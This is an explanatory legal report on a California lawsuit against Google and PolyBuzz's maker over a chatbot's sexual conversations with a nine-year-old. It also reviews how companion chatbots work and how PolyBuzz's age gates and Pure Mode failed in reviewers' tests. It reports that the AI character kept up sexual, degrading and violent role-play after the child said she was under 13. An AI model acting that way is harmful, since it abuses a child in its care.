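# The lawsuit against Google and the maker of PolyBuzz over a nine-year-old's use of a sexual chatbot

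## The lawsuit and the parties

In early December 2026, a California mother, Nadeze Connelly, sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the maker of the chatbot app PolyBuzz, in Los Angeles County Superior Court over sexual conversations between her nine-year-old daughter and the chatbot. Connelly alleges that her daughter saw an advertisement for PolyBuzz on Google's YouTube and installed the app from Google's app store. PolyBuzz is a companion chatbot, an AI program that plays a character and keeps up a personal relationship with its user through conversation.

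The case is only days old, and Connelly's allegations are unproven. She made them in a complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit, and will have to support them with evidence later. Barmann (2026) describes them at some length in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured*, an article for the San Francisco news site SFist. He writes that neither company had commented as of 4 December.

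### What Connelly alleges

The girl watched YouTube on an account associated with a child under 13. An advertisement there for PolyBuzz led her to the app on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones. Google Play lists PolyBuzz as mature, for users 17 and up, but she installed it anyway. Connelly's lawyer Zachary Zaharoff says that neither the store nor the app checked her age or showed her a warning or disclaimer, according to *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026), an unsigned local report from Focal News.

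In an early chat the girl indicated that she was under 13, but the conversation still became sexual. The character played a classmate of hers and sent messages that described sexual contact with her and used degrading language. According to Focal News' account of the logs, this went on for days, and some of the role-play was violent.

Connelly noticed a change in her daughter's behavior and put her in therapy, which is continuing. She also read the chat logs. Neither Barmann nor Focal News explains how she found them, or whether she did so before or after the therapy began.

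The account's link to a child under 13, the advertisement, the girl's statement about her age, the content of the chats and the therapy are all claims from the complaint, as reporters relay it (for the advertisement, Barmann relies on the television station KRON4). In a written statement, Connelly described her horror at the logs. In an interview with NBC Bay Area, she described the change in her daughter, saying that something in the girl "broke". Anyone can check the app's rating in the store.

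The chat logs are probably the most reliable evidence, since Cloud Whale presumably has its own copy and could easily expose a misquotation. The claim that there was no age check is less certain. Barmann also cites a review by the parenting site Bright Canary, which found weak age verification on PolyBuzz's mobile app and none on its website. Both accounts could be right if the app asked for an age without verifying it, or if Cloud Whale changed the sign-up screens at some point.

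Zaharoff goes further and says that Google targeted the advertisement at the girl "knowing she was a minor". The reported basis for this claim is the account. But a company's computers can hold a record that no employee has looked at, and the advertising system may or may not have used it. The two sides will probably dispute whether such a record amounts to knowledge.

### The people and companies involved

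Connelly is suing on her daughter's behalf because a child cannot conduct a lawsuit herself. *Google, PolyBuzz sued over alleged abuse of nine-year-old girl* (Bradley, 2026), a report for the television station KTVU, identifies her lawyers as Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, a firm from Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

One of the firm's partners previously sat on the six-lawyer committee that ran a national privacy case against Google. The plaintiffs alleged that Google's advertising auctions shared users' personal information with thousands of advertisers and other companies. The case reached a proposed settlement in September 2025, according to Cotchett Pitre & McCarthy (2025). The firm has also sued social media companies on behalf of the school authorities of San Mateo County, a suit it announced in *The San Mateo County Board of Education and the San Mateo Superintendent*. It therefore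 has experience with both the advertising business and the argument that technology companies harm children. Zaharoff's remarks to reporters are advocacy for the firm's side of the case.

Google, based in Mountain View, California, is a subsidiary of Alphabet. Barmann first writes that Connelly is suing "Google/Alphabet", but later lists only Google and Cloud Whale as defendants. Google did not make PolyBuzz, but it owns YouTube, where the advertisement allegedly ran, and Google Play, which allegedly supplied the app.

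Google's position is unusual for a case of this kind. Connelly's case against it rests on the advertisement and the download, and nothing in Barmann's account suggests that Google has a stake in Cloud Whale. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, another companion chatbot service, after her son's death by suicide. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* recounts that she also sued Google, which had invested heavily in that company. Two months later Texas parents brought a product liability suit against Character.AI. One of the children in that case was also nine when she first used the service, Michigan Public (2024) reported, and her family alleged that exposure to sexual content led her to develop sexualized behavior too early. Other families are suing OpenAI over deaths and self-harm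 that they blame on its own product, ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* follows those cases in a San Francisco court.

Cloud Whale is far less well known than its app, PolyBuzz, which has more than 50 million downloads on Google Play. The app is advertised as having "over 10 million AI characters", in categories that range from anime and horror to several with sexual themes. Barmann, a reporter, writes that its chatbots are designed to start flirtatious and sexualized conversation, a description Cloud Whale may well dispute. The app also has a setting called Pure Mode, meant to keep adult material out of chats. Neither Barmann nor Focal News mentions whether it was on when the girl used the app.

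### How a companion chatbot works

The character runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the end, and repeats until the reply is complete. Much of the difference between characters comes from the text the app gives the model to continue.

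In a typical design, the text sent to the model begins with a part the user does not see. This part contains the company's general instructions and a description of the character's name, temperament, way of talking and relationship to the user (a classmate, say). The company or another user may have written the description. Character.AI, for instance, offers both kinds, and who wrote the "classmate" in Connelly's case could matter a good deal when the lawyers argue over who is responsible for its messages. The conversation so far follows the description. Each time the user sends a message, the app adds it to the end and runs the model on the entire text to produce the character's next line.

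The model itself normally keeps nothing from one message to the next. The character seems to remember its user because the app resends the earlier chat with each new message. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the app has to cut or summarize the older parts of a long chat, and something the user typed on the first day may no longer be included on the third.

Earlier messages also affect what the chatbot writes next. If the last twenty messages read like a romance, the next one will probably be romantic too, and a character description written for flirtation makes that more likely.

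The model receives a child's statement that she is under 13 as one more line of text. It may generate a reply that fits the statement, perhaps by breaking off the scene, or it may just as well generate one that treats the age as part of the story, since people in a role-play do invent ages for their characters. Instructions in the hidden text can make the first kind of reply more likely, but they do not guarantee it. For more dependable protection, the company has to build a safeguard around the model, such as a second program that scans messages for signs of a child and then locks or restricts the account. Connelly's lawyers will surely want to find out early on whether Cloud Whale had such a program and, if it did, what happened to this girl's message.

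### The claims

One of Connelly's three claims is negligence. She has to show that each company owed her daughter a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused her daughter's injury. Causation is often hard to prove for psychological harm, which can have several causes at once.

She also claims product liability, the rule that those who make or sell a defective product are legally responsible for the injuries it causes, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Even if she cannot show that anyone at Cloud Whale was careless, she may be able to show that the app was defectively designed or should have carried a warning.

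Her remaining claim is under SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026 and sets safety duties for operators. Neither Barmann nor Focal News gives dates for the chats, and any that took place before the law took effect would probably fall outside it.

Barmann reports that the negligence claim is against both companies, but does not make clear whether the other two claims are as well. This matters for Google because it neither built nor runs PolyBuzz.

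Connelly seeks damages for emotional distress. Neither report gives a sum, and the complaint may not include one, because personal injury complaints in California do not state the amount demanded.

### What happens next

The defendants respond next. In California, they generally have 30 days to do so after the plaintiff formally delivers the court papers. If Cloud Whale is based abroad, delivery could take months, and the company could also dispute the court's power over it.

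A defendant can file an answer, which admits or denies the allegations and lists its defenses, or it can first file a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. In that motion, the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if everything in the complaint were true, so the judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true when ruling on it. Google lost such a motion in another case, over the transcription of customer-service calls. The judge there wrote that the court had to "accept the allegations of the operative complaint as true", as Top Class Actions (2025) reported. If Google loses a motion to dismiss here, the judge will have decided only that Connelly's account, if true, could make Google liable.

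Google might also prefer a federal court. A North Carolina couple's suit over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Gemini, Google's own chatbot, recently moved to one, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Moving this case looks harder. The usual grounds for being in federal court are that the plaintiff makes a claim under federal law, or that the plaintiffs and defendants come from different states. All three claims that reporters describe arise under California law, and Connelly and Google are both Californian.

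If the case survives, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. The lawyers, at least, would learn much of what outsiders cannot now know. Google should have records of the account's age setting and of how the advertisement came to run. Cloud Whale should have the full logs, the character's description and the settings on the girl's account. The companies can ask about the therapy, who set up the phone or tablet, and what else the girl had seen online, which can make discovery the most painful part of a lawsuit for a family.

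After discovery, a defendant often asks for summary judgment, in which the judge decides the case without a trial because there is no genuine dispute over the important facts. Google won a case that way in August 2026, when the judge found that the contract allowed it to end a free version of Google Apps. Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026), an announcement by Google's lawyers, notes that the case had been pending since 2022. It was a class action and did not involve children, so it is only a rough guide to how long Connelly may wait.

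Most civil suits settle before trial. Because the plaintiff here is a child, a California judge would have to approve any settlement and would consider whether it served her interests. The companies could settle without admitting fault, and many of the facts might then never become public.

If the parties don't settle, the case can go to a jury. Connelly would have to persuade at least nine of twelve jurors that her claims are more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a prosecutor needs.

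## The family's case

Connelly's lawyers will probably tell those jurors that Google or PolyBuzz's maker could cheaply have stopped the girl at the advertisement, at the download and again when she typed that she was under 13, and that neither did. Zaharoff also suggests a motive in remarks quoted by Focal News, saying that companies could do more "but they don't because it would affect their revenue".

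### Negligence

Connelly has to prove that each company owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused damage.

Under California's Civil Code, people and companies have a duty to use ordinary care and are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to do so. Courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons. Cloud Whale runs the software that produced the messages, so it would struggle to argue that it owed its users no care. It may argue that it owed none to a nine-year-old who was not supposed to be on an app for 17-year-olds. But the duty extends to people a company can foresee hurting, and a free app with anime characters, advertised on YouTube, will foreseeably attract some children.

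Google's duty is easier to contest. In California, a defendant who did not help create a danger normally has no duty to protect others from it, unless the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, as a school has with its pupils. The California Supreme Court restated this rule in 2021 in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*. Connelly's lawyers therefore need to focus on what Google did more than on what it failed to do. That may be why Zaharoff says Google "lured" the girl with a targeted advertisement, because if Google's system selected her to see the app, Google helped create the danger.

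Breach means falling short of what a reasonably careful company would have done. The best evidence against Cloud Whale is the girl's own message. Whatever the sign-up screen asked, the company's servers then held a statement that the user was a young child. Connelly can also point to Pure Mode, a setting that Cloud Whale had already built. According to Barmann, nobody can turn it off once it is on, so the company would have had to apply it to the girl's account only once. Earlier this year, Bright Canary's reviewer called PolyBuzz "wildly inappropriate" for children and complained that it had no parental controls. If the review came out before the chats, Cloud Whale had public notice of the problem.

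The family could argue that Google breached its duty of care through the advertisement or the download, and the advertisement looks like the stronger argument. A store often cannot tell who is holding the phone, but it is harder to excuse an advertising system that has a child's age on file and still shows her an app for users 17 and up. If Google's own rules forbade this, jurors could treat those rules as evidence of what a careful company does, though a company is not automatically negligent when it breaks its own rules.

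The carelessness must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, though not necessarily the only one. It generally does not count if the same harm would have happened anyway. The link to Cloud Whale is fairly direct, because the girl would not have received the later messages if the app had locked her account when she gave her age. The link to Google is less direct. Without the advertisement, she might never have heard of PolyBuzz, or a classmate might have told her about it the next week. If the store had turned her away, she could perhaps have used PolyBuzz's website, which according to Bright Canary does not ask users to verify their age. Google will surely raise these points. Connelly's lawyers can reply that a child who taps an advertisement and an install button would not necessarily go looking for a website.

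Finally, the family must prove damage. California allows damages for emotional distress without a physical injury, but its courts are wary of such claims. The plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant breached a duty owed directly to her and that her distress is serious, meaning more than an ordinary person could be expected to cope with. The nine-year-old's continuing therapy is decent evidence of serious distress, though how far such chats injure children is a question for experts. Connelly's own horror at reading the logs probably adds nothing to the award, because a relative can generally recover for the shock of another person's injury only if she was there when it happened and understood what she was seeing.

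### Product liability

Unlike negligence, strict product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than the company's conduct. The California Supreme Court introduced strict product liability in 1963 so that makers of defective products, rather than the people injured, would bear the cost of the injuries. Families now often plead it against chatbot companies. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods, discusses one such suit against OpenAI in the same Los Angeles court. The parents suing Google over their 13-year-old's use of Gemini also plead defective design and failure to warn, according to *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by their lawyers at EdTech Law Center. Whether a chatbot's output can be a product is disputed.

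In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways a plaintiff can prove that a product's design is defective. Under the first, the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. An adult who picks a character from one of PolyBuzz's sexual categories would presumably expect it to stop if the user said she was a child, even though that adult expects sexual conversation. Use by children is also foreseeable, even if Cloud Whale never intended it.

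Courts reserve this test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Cloud Whale could argue that jurors have no such experience with how a language model handles a statement about age, and that they need engineers to explain it. Connelly's lawyers would answer that jurors don't need an engineer to know what should happen when a nine-year-old gives her age in a sexual chat. I expect a judge would find this a close question.

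The other test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. It helps plaintiffs considerably because once Connelly shows that the design caused the injury, Cloud Whale must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost by it. Cloud Whale can hardly call a restricted mode infeasible when it already offers Pure Mode. It could still argue that making Pure Mode the default, or demanding proof of age from everyone, would drive away adults and require users to hand over identity documents. That objection has merit, but it is weaker against the narrower proposal that the app should restrict an account after its user says she is under 13.

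A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The maker must warn of dangers that ordinary users would not recognize, if it knew of them or could have known of them from the scientific knowledge of the time. Zaharoff says that the girl saw no warning. The companies will point to the 17+ rating on the store page, and Connelly can reply that a parent cannot learn from an age rating that the characters will start sexual conversations themselves. Causation is harder to prove, because a nine-year-old might have tapped past any warning. The claim makes more sense if the missing warning is one to the mother, such as a message to her phone when her daughter tried to install the app.

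Strict liability applies not only to a product's maker but also to the businesses that distribute and sell it, such as wholesalers and shops. This could affect how much the girl collects, because since 1986 each defendant in a Californian negligence case has had to pay only its own percentage of the damages for emotional distress. If a jury put 80% of the fault on Cloud Whale, and Cloud Whale never paid, she would lose 80% of those damages. In 1997 a Californian appeal court held in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* that this limit does not apply among companies in the same product's chain of distribution. If Google is in that chain, she could collect the full amount from Google.

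### Amazon and the exploding battery

The best precedent for treating Google as part of the chain of distribution is the California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020). Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon in 2016 for $12.30. The listing named the seller as "E-Life", an invented name used by Lenoge Technology (HK). Amazon took her payment, shipped the battery from its Oakland warehouse in an Amazon box and kept $4.87 of the price. The battery later exploded, and Bolger spent two weeks in hospital with burns. When she sued, Lenoge never appeared in court, and she learned that delivering the papers to another company, in China, could take two to three years.

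Amazon argued that it only ran a marketplace and that Lenoge was the seller. The trial judge agreed, but the appeal court reversed the decision. The judges wrote that Amazon was "pivotal in bringing the product here to the consumer", whether it was called a retailer, a distributor or a facilitator. They relied on older cases in which a business was strictly liable for goods it had never held or never technically sold.

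The court also considered whether holding Amazon liable would serve the purposes of strict liability. An injured customer may have no one else they can realistically sue, as in Bolger's case. Amazon could press its sellers to make safer products, and had begun to demand safety certificates from new sellers of replacement batteries. It could also pass the cost of injuries back to sellers through its contracts and fees. The court contrasted Amazon with companies that finance equipment, which are not strictly liable because they have no continuing relationship with the maker and so no influence over safety. It also held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claim rested on Amazon's own role in distributing the product, not on the content of Lenoge's listing.

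The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the law firm Proskauer. Another appeal court then followed it in *Loomis v. Amazon*, a case about a hoverboard that a third party had shipped. So the warehouse and the Amazon box, which were prominent in Bolger's case, are not essential to liability.

Much of this applies to Google Play. Google runs the store, sets the terms for developers, controls the format of the listing and can remove an app. It can require an age check as a condition of sale, much as Amazon required battery certificates. If the advertisement did lead the girl to the store, Google also attracted the customer. If Cloud Whale is as hard to reach as Lenoge, the point about having nobody else to sue applies equally.

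A free app still differs from a physical product such as a battery. The girl presumably paid nothing to install it, and Google may have earned no commission. This probably doesn't defeat the claim, because the California Court of Appeal accepted that strict liability requires neither a sale nor a transfer of ownership. Google also presumably charged Cloud Whale for the advertisement, but advertising alone would not be enough. Amazon cited a leading summary of American product law under which firms that only advertise a product are not strictly liable for it, and the court answered that Amazon did far more than advertise. Connelly's claim therefore has to rely on Google's app store as well as the advertising on YouTube.

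The more serious difference is that the battery that burned Bolger was the object Amazon had sent her, while the messages that allegedly harmed Connelly's daughter did not exist when she installed PolyBuzz. Cloud Whale's system generated them over the following days, and they never passed through Google's store. Connelly's lawyers can answer that the defect lies in the app's failure to check ages and in its adult default, both present on the day of the download. A store employee posing as a child could have found both problems in an afternoon. This seems to me the right way to plead the case, and it also has the advantage of keeping the argument away from the content of the chats.

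The judges left Google room to argue that the ruling does not cover it. They said they were deciding only about Amazon and this battery, and expressed no opinion on other websites that carry other people's products. They also did not find that the battery was defective, which Bolger still had to prove. The case does not help with negligence either, because Bolger had not properly defended her negligence claims and the court let Amazon's victory on them stand.

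### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Google has already lost one trial in Los Angeles County Superior Court over harm to a child. The 20-year-old plaintiff, known as K.G.M., said that the design of YouTube and of Meta's Instagram had addicted her at a young age. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the jury found both companies to blame for her depression and anxiety. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jurors found that each company had negligently designed or operated its platform and that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026). They also found that the companies had failed to warn of the danger.

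Half of the $6 million was compensation and half was punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The jury put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on Google's YouTube, so Meta's share was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million. Two jurors consistently sided with the companies, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), but the verdict still had one more vote than it needed. K.G.M. had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

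On June 9, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to grant the companies a new trial or set the verdict aside. She wrote of "substantial evidence suggesting that YouTube prioritized its own profits" over the safety of minors, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s side. The verdict could still be overturned, because Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube soon did the same, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

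YouTube settled the next test case in June, before it reached a jury. The plaintiff was a minor known as R.K.C., and the terms are confidential, according to Engadget's *YouTube settles early test case over social media harm to children* (2026). Google said that the parties had resolved the matter amicably and that it remained focused on age-appropriate products and parental controls. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, but Google also had reason to avoid a run of bad verdicts, because more than 3,300 similar suits were pending in California's state courts and another 2,600 in federal court there.

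The verdict is encouraging for Connelly because jurors in the court where she is suing blamed Google for a child's psychological injury, even though there was no physical wound and another company was more at fault, and the judge let them. But a jury verdict does not bind other courts, and the facts were quite different. K.G.M. complained about features that affected her over years of compulsive use, while Connelly's daughter allegedly saw one advertisement and used one app for days. K.G.M. was also harmed by Google's own product, YouTube, whereas Google's part in the PolyBuzz case ended, as far as anyone has reported, with the download.

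Content poses a further difficulty. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Kuhl upheld the verdict partly because the jurors had repeatedly been told not to consider content. That instruction is workable in a case about features that keep children watching, but it would be strange in one about sexual messages to a nine-year-old. Against Google, the family could perhaps work within it by arguing only about how the advertising system chose its audience and how the store handled the download. Against Cloud Whale, the messages are the injury, and the girl's lawyers would have to argue that the company is responsible for them because its own system wrote them.

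The verdict also does little to support the strict liability claim. In 2023 Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims in this group of cases but let negligence claims continue. Connelly therefore cannot cite K.G.M.'s win as proof that software is a product, though another judge may see a downloadable app differently.

### Where the case is weakest

If the logs are as reporters describe them, the negligence claim against Cloud Whale looks strong. The claims against Google are much less secure, mainly because it is unclear what its systems did with the girl's age. An account "associated with" a child could be one a parent set up for her, or an ordinary account with some other sign of a young user. Google's advertising records should show which it was, whether the age setting was active when the advertisement ran, and what audience Cloud Whale had asked for. Evidence that Google's system had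 her age and showed the advertisement anyway would greatly strengthen the case against Google, while evidence that she was watching on an adult's account would badly damage it. The advertisement's content also matters, since one with cartoon classmates would look far worse to a jury than one plainly meant for adults.

Connelly also needs to prove that her daughter got to the app from YouTube. Advertising systems commonly log a tap on an ad and match it to a later installation, so there may be a record of this. Without one, Connelly would have to rely on her daughter's memory, and a nine-year-old may not reliably remember which screen came first.

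Complaints would help the family's case against both companies. Amazon showed that it could spot a dangerous seller and act when it suspended Lenoge's account after a cluster of safety reports about the seller's laptop batteries. If parents had already reported PolyBuzz to Google, or if Cloud Whale's staff had discussed children on the app, neither company could easily claim to be surprised. K.G.M.'s lawyers credited internal documents of that kind with showing that the companies in that case had put profits ahead of children.

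The type of injury could defeat the strict liability claim even if the rest of it succeeds. In Bolger's case, the court repeated the rule that strict liability covers only "physical harm to person or property". The judges were distinguishing injuries from purely financial losses and had no reason to consider psychological harm, so Connelly's lawyers can argue that the phrase was never meant to exclude a traumatized child. The wording is still a problem for the family because it appears in their best precedent. A diagnosis with physical symptoms, such as lasting loss of sleep, would make the argument easier. School or medical records from before the chats would also help, because the companies will look for other explanations for the change in the child.

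The companies will probably also ask why a nine-year-old was alone with the app for days. In California, a parent's carelessness does not bar a child's claim, but jurors can assign the parent part of the fault, which would reduce what each company pays for distress under the negligence claim. Connelly's best answer would be evidence that she had set up a child's account and reasonably relied on it. That evidence would also strengthen the case against Google.

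## The app maker's case and PolyBuzz's safeguards

Cloud Whale has not answered the lawsuit. Judging by its published rules and advertising, part of its defense will probably be that PolyBuzz is an app for adults, that it had several safeguards to keep children away from sexual material, and that the girl got past them. A few reviewers have tested those safeguards and found that they worked poorly.

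### The app and its maker

PolyBuzz launched in 2023 as Poly.AI. Wikipedia's *User:PolyBuzz/PolyBuzz*, a draft article from an account with the app's name, dates the launch to May 2023 and the name change to November 2024. Anyone could have registered that account, but other records roughly match its dates. AppGoblin's *PolyBuzz*, an app-tracking page, puts the first Android release in June 2023. Cloud Whale applied to trademark the new name on October 7, 2024, according to the directory entry *POLYBUZZ Trademark*.

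Around the start of 2026, AppGoblin counted 36.8 million Android installations and about 1.6 million new ones a month. At that pace, the app would have passed 50 million in the autumn, which fits the figure Google Play now shows. Installations are not the same as users, since many people delete an app the day they install it.

Users create most of PolyBuzz's characters, according to *Is PolyBuzz AI Safe for Kids?*, a review by Elsa for the software company AirDroid. Anyone can invent a character's personality and backstory, choose its voice and picture, and keep it private or publish it.

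Cloud Whale earns money from advertising, subscriptions and virtual coins. The App Store's *PolyBuzz* page lists subscriptions from $9.90 to $29.90 a month, and packs of coins from $2.49 for 1,000 to $19.90 for 20,000. Users who don't pay can collect coins by watching ads and returning daily. The most expensive subscription includes a "Passion model" designed mostly for sexual role-play, according to *Is PolyBuzz safe for kids?*, an undated guide from Qustodio, which makes parental-control software. The company might say that its most explicit product requires a payment few nine-year-olds could make. But no report suggests that Connelly's daughter paid for anything, so the messages in the complaint presumably came from the free version.

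Little is public about Cloud Whale, a limited liability company with an address in Wilmington, Delaware. *Cloud Whale Interactive Technology LLC*, a directory page on its 29 American trademark filings, does not name an owner. Delaware does not require such companies to disclose their owners when they register. Many have an address there but no staff, so it is unclear where the people who run PolyBuzz work.

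The address still helps Connelly. If Cloud Whale was formed in Delaware, it must keep an agent there to accept court papers, which would spare her the years Angela Bolger faced trying to reach a company in China. Collecting after a win could be harder if the company keeps its money elsewhere.

### What Cloud Whale could argue

Cloud Whale can say that it told children not to use the app. Under its terms of service, as quoted by Qustodio, use by minors is "strictly prohibited", and the mobile app asks new users for a birth date. Apple rates the app 18+ and warns of frequent "sexual content or nudity". Barmann found a 17+ rating on Google Play, while Elsa reports 18+ in both stores, possibly because Google shows different labels in different countries. Both stores base their ratings on a questionnaire that the developer fills in, so Cloud Whale presumably told them about the sexual content.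 That makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding the content, but also harder for the company to claim it didn't know about it.

Cloud Whale can also point to measures inside the app. In an October 18, 2024 press release, Poly AI (2024) promised to put all public content through several rounds of automated and human review, and to offer younger users a Teen Mode, now usually called Pure Mode. More recently, the app has gained some parental controls.

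Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and Cloud Whale could claim that it took more care than its competitors. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, a study by pediatric researchers (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), examined the policies of 15 companion chatbots. Nine had a minimum age of 18, but only five of the 15 had any standard procedure for checking age, and typing in a birth date counted as one. PolyBuzz's mobile app would pass that test. In California, however, other companies' practices are only evidence of reasonable care, and a jury can decide that a whole industry has been careless.

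The company's own advertising complicates this defense. The 2024 press release says there is a safe chatbot for children, because Teen Mode keeps content "safe and appropriate for children". (The release does not name Cloud Whale, but its contact email uses the same domain as PolyBuzz's identifier on Google Play.) Qustodio quotes a company guide that describes the app as "tailored for young users". The Google Play description that AppGoblin copied invites people to "start a rizz story" ("rizz" is teenage slang for charm). Cloud Whale could answer that "young users" means young adults and that a 2024 press release has no bearing on who may use the app now, but it would have more trouble explaining why an app that bans everyone under 18 needs a teen mode.

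FlashGet Kids' *Is polybuzz AI safe*, a page from another seller of parental controls, says most PolyBuzz users are between 18 and 24. It gives no source. If the figure is based on the ages users enter at sign-up, a nine-year-old who claimed to be 20 would be counted in that group.

Cloud Whale may also argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words. That argument does not depend on how good the safeguards were.

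### How the safeguards did when people tried them

Nearly all published tests of PolyBuzz come from companies that sell products to worried parents and so have a reason to emphasize the dangers. Bright Canary makes a monitoring app, AirDroid and Qustodio sell parental controls, and each recommends its own product in its review. There seems to be no independent test of PolyBuzz. Brewster and colleagues do not name the app in their article, and they left out chatbots with pornographic content. Still, the reviewers describe specific screens and settings, and Cloud Whale could easily use its own records to show any errors in those descriptions.

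The most detailed test is Bright Canary's review, *Is Polybuzz Safe for Kids?* (Nelson, 2026). Nelson set up one account as an adult and another as a 14-year-old, using a Gmail address registered to a ten-year-old for the second. The mobile app asked for a birth date and accepted her answer without verifying it, and the conflict with the Gmail account evidently did not stop her. Users could also change their birth date once, so a child could switch to an adult age after a parent had set up the account properly, and the parent could not switch it back. On the website, Nelson found no question about age.

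The review is dated April 6, 2026, but some of it is probably older. Nelson writes that Poly.ai became PolyBuzz in January "of this year", but the app had its new name well before 2026, so her test may date from 2025.

Elsa's review, updated on November 2, 2026, describes much the same weakness. When she signed up on the website, it asked only for her email address. The app asked for a birth date and required users to be 18, but didn't verify the answer. Qustodio also reports a birth date screen in the app and no age check on the website. So the website apparently still had no age check a month before Connelly sued, and anyone the app turned away could use the website instead.

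The app seems to have changed. Nelson was able to create an account for an imaginary 14-year-old, but Elsa says users must give a birth date that makes them at least 18. Cloud Whale may have barred teenagers between the two tests. FlashGet Kids, again without citing a source, mentions recent efforts to improve age checks and restrict younger users to a "Viewing Mode", but says minors easily get around these measures.

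A stricter birth date screen does little to stop a child who lies. *Age Matters* (2026), an independent study of user reviews of apps, found that minors giving a false age at sign-up were a recurring concern. The study covers apps in general, but nothing about PolyBuzz suggests that it would be an exception.

#### Pure Mode and the review of characters

Nelson used the 14-year-old's account, with Pure Mode on, to open the Explore tab, where the app displays its public characters. The front page showed her a simulated school shooting, a suggestive scenario about two roommates and one bed, and what looked like an incest role-play. This counts against both Pure Mode and Cloud Whale's screening, because the Explore tab is the part of the app that the company says it screens.

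But Nelson does not report what the characters wrote to her with Pure Mode on, and she looked only once at a front page that changes, which is a small sample. Elsa searched for suggestive characters with Pure Mode on and got into sexual conversations "with minimal effort". She probably had an adult's account, since the app would not have given her any other, so her test doesn't establish what Cloud Whale would have shown a user it knew was a child. FlashGet Kids also describes a test with accounts set to age 14, but the details match Nelson's so closely that it is probably retelling hers.

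Elsa adds that Pure Mode is on by default. If it already was when Connelly's daughter signed up, that weakens one of the family's better arguments, that the app starts everyone in an adult setting. Nelson explains that the company switches Pure Mode on automatically for teenagers and does not let them disable it, which is narrower than Barmann's statement that nobody can turn it off. Based on the two reviews, Pure Mode should have been on for the girl unless she gave an adult's age and then switched it off. If it was on, it failed to block the messages in the complaint, and Cloud Whale would have to defend that failure, so the default setting would not necessarily help the company.

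It would also help to know who created the "classmate" and whether it was public. If it was a public character, Cloud Whale's reviewers either approved it or missed it. If the girl made it herself and kept it private, the company can say it never came up for review.

#### Private chats

The harm that Connelly alleges took place in a private chat, where Cloud Whale promised the least protection. The 2024 press release advertised private conversation without content filters and told users that neither the characters' creators nor the company could see their chats. Cloud Whale might now cite that promise and say that none of its staff saw the girl's message about her age.

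This is a weak excuse, because a program could have scanned the messages for signs of a child without any employee reading them. The promise may also have been inaccurate, since FlashGet Kids reports that the company stores all conversations and can access them.

There is also some evidence that Cloud Whale can police private material. In an App Store review, a subscriber who had used the app since 2023 complained that most of her private characters "have been flagged as violation". The developer told another unhappy user that it was working to refine its moderation. Checking a character's description is easier than checking a live conversation, but if Cloud Whale checks private characters, it will struggle to convince a jury that its privacy promise prevented it from checking private chats.

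#### Parental controls

Nelson found "zero" parental controls. Qustodio found some, which let families limit time on the app and see how much a child uses it, but not what the child reads or writes there. Its guide is undated but cites the firm's 2025 annual report, so it can't be much older than the end of that year. In November 2026 Elsa listed three controls, which let a parent see daily and weekly use, block the app at certain hours, and force Pure Mode on. Cloud Whale most likely added the controls after Nelson's test. If so, whether Connelly could have used them depends on when her daughter had the app, which is still unknown.

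The parental controls would not have helped the nine-year-old much in any case. Elsa found that the child must first add the parent's account, and that the parent must then accept through an emailed link because the app shows no notification. The controls don't apply on the website. Setting them up requires a parent who already knows about the app and a child willing to cooperate, and neither is likely when a nine-year-old has found PolyBuzz on her own.

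### The birth date the girl may have entered

Zaharoff says that the app did not check the girl's age, while three reviewers describe a birth date screen. Both can be right, because the reviewers saw an age gate, a screen that asks for an age and accepts whatever the user enters. Age verification means checking the answer against evidence such as an identity document or a face scan, and none of the three found such a check. Brewster and colleagues use the term more loosely and count a birth date screen as age verification, as does Barmann when he summarizes Nelson's review.

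The allegation that the girl saw no warning is harder to reconcile with the reviews, since a screen that turns away anyone under 18 is a kind of warning. She may have used an earlier version of the app with a milder screen, the app may have let her chat before she registered, or she may have tapped through the screen and forgotten it. Cloud Whale's records should settle the matter, because a company that collects birth dates normally stores them and any later changes to them.

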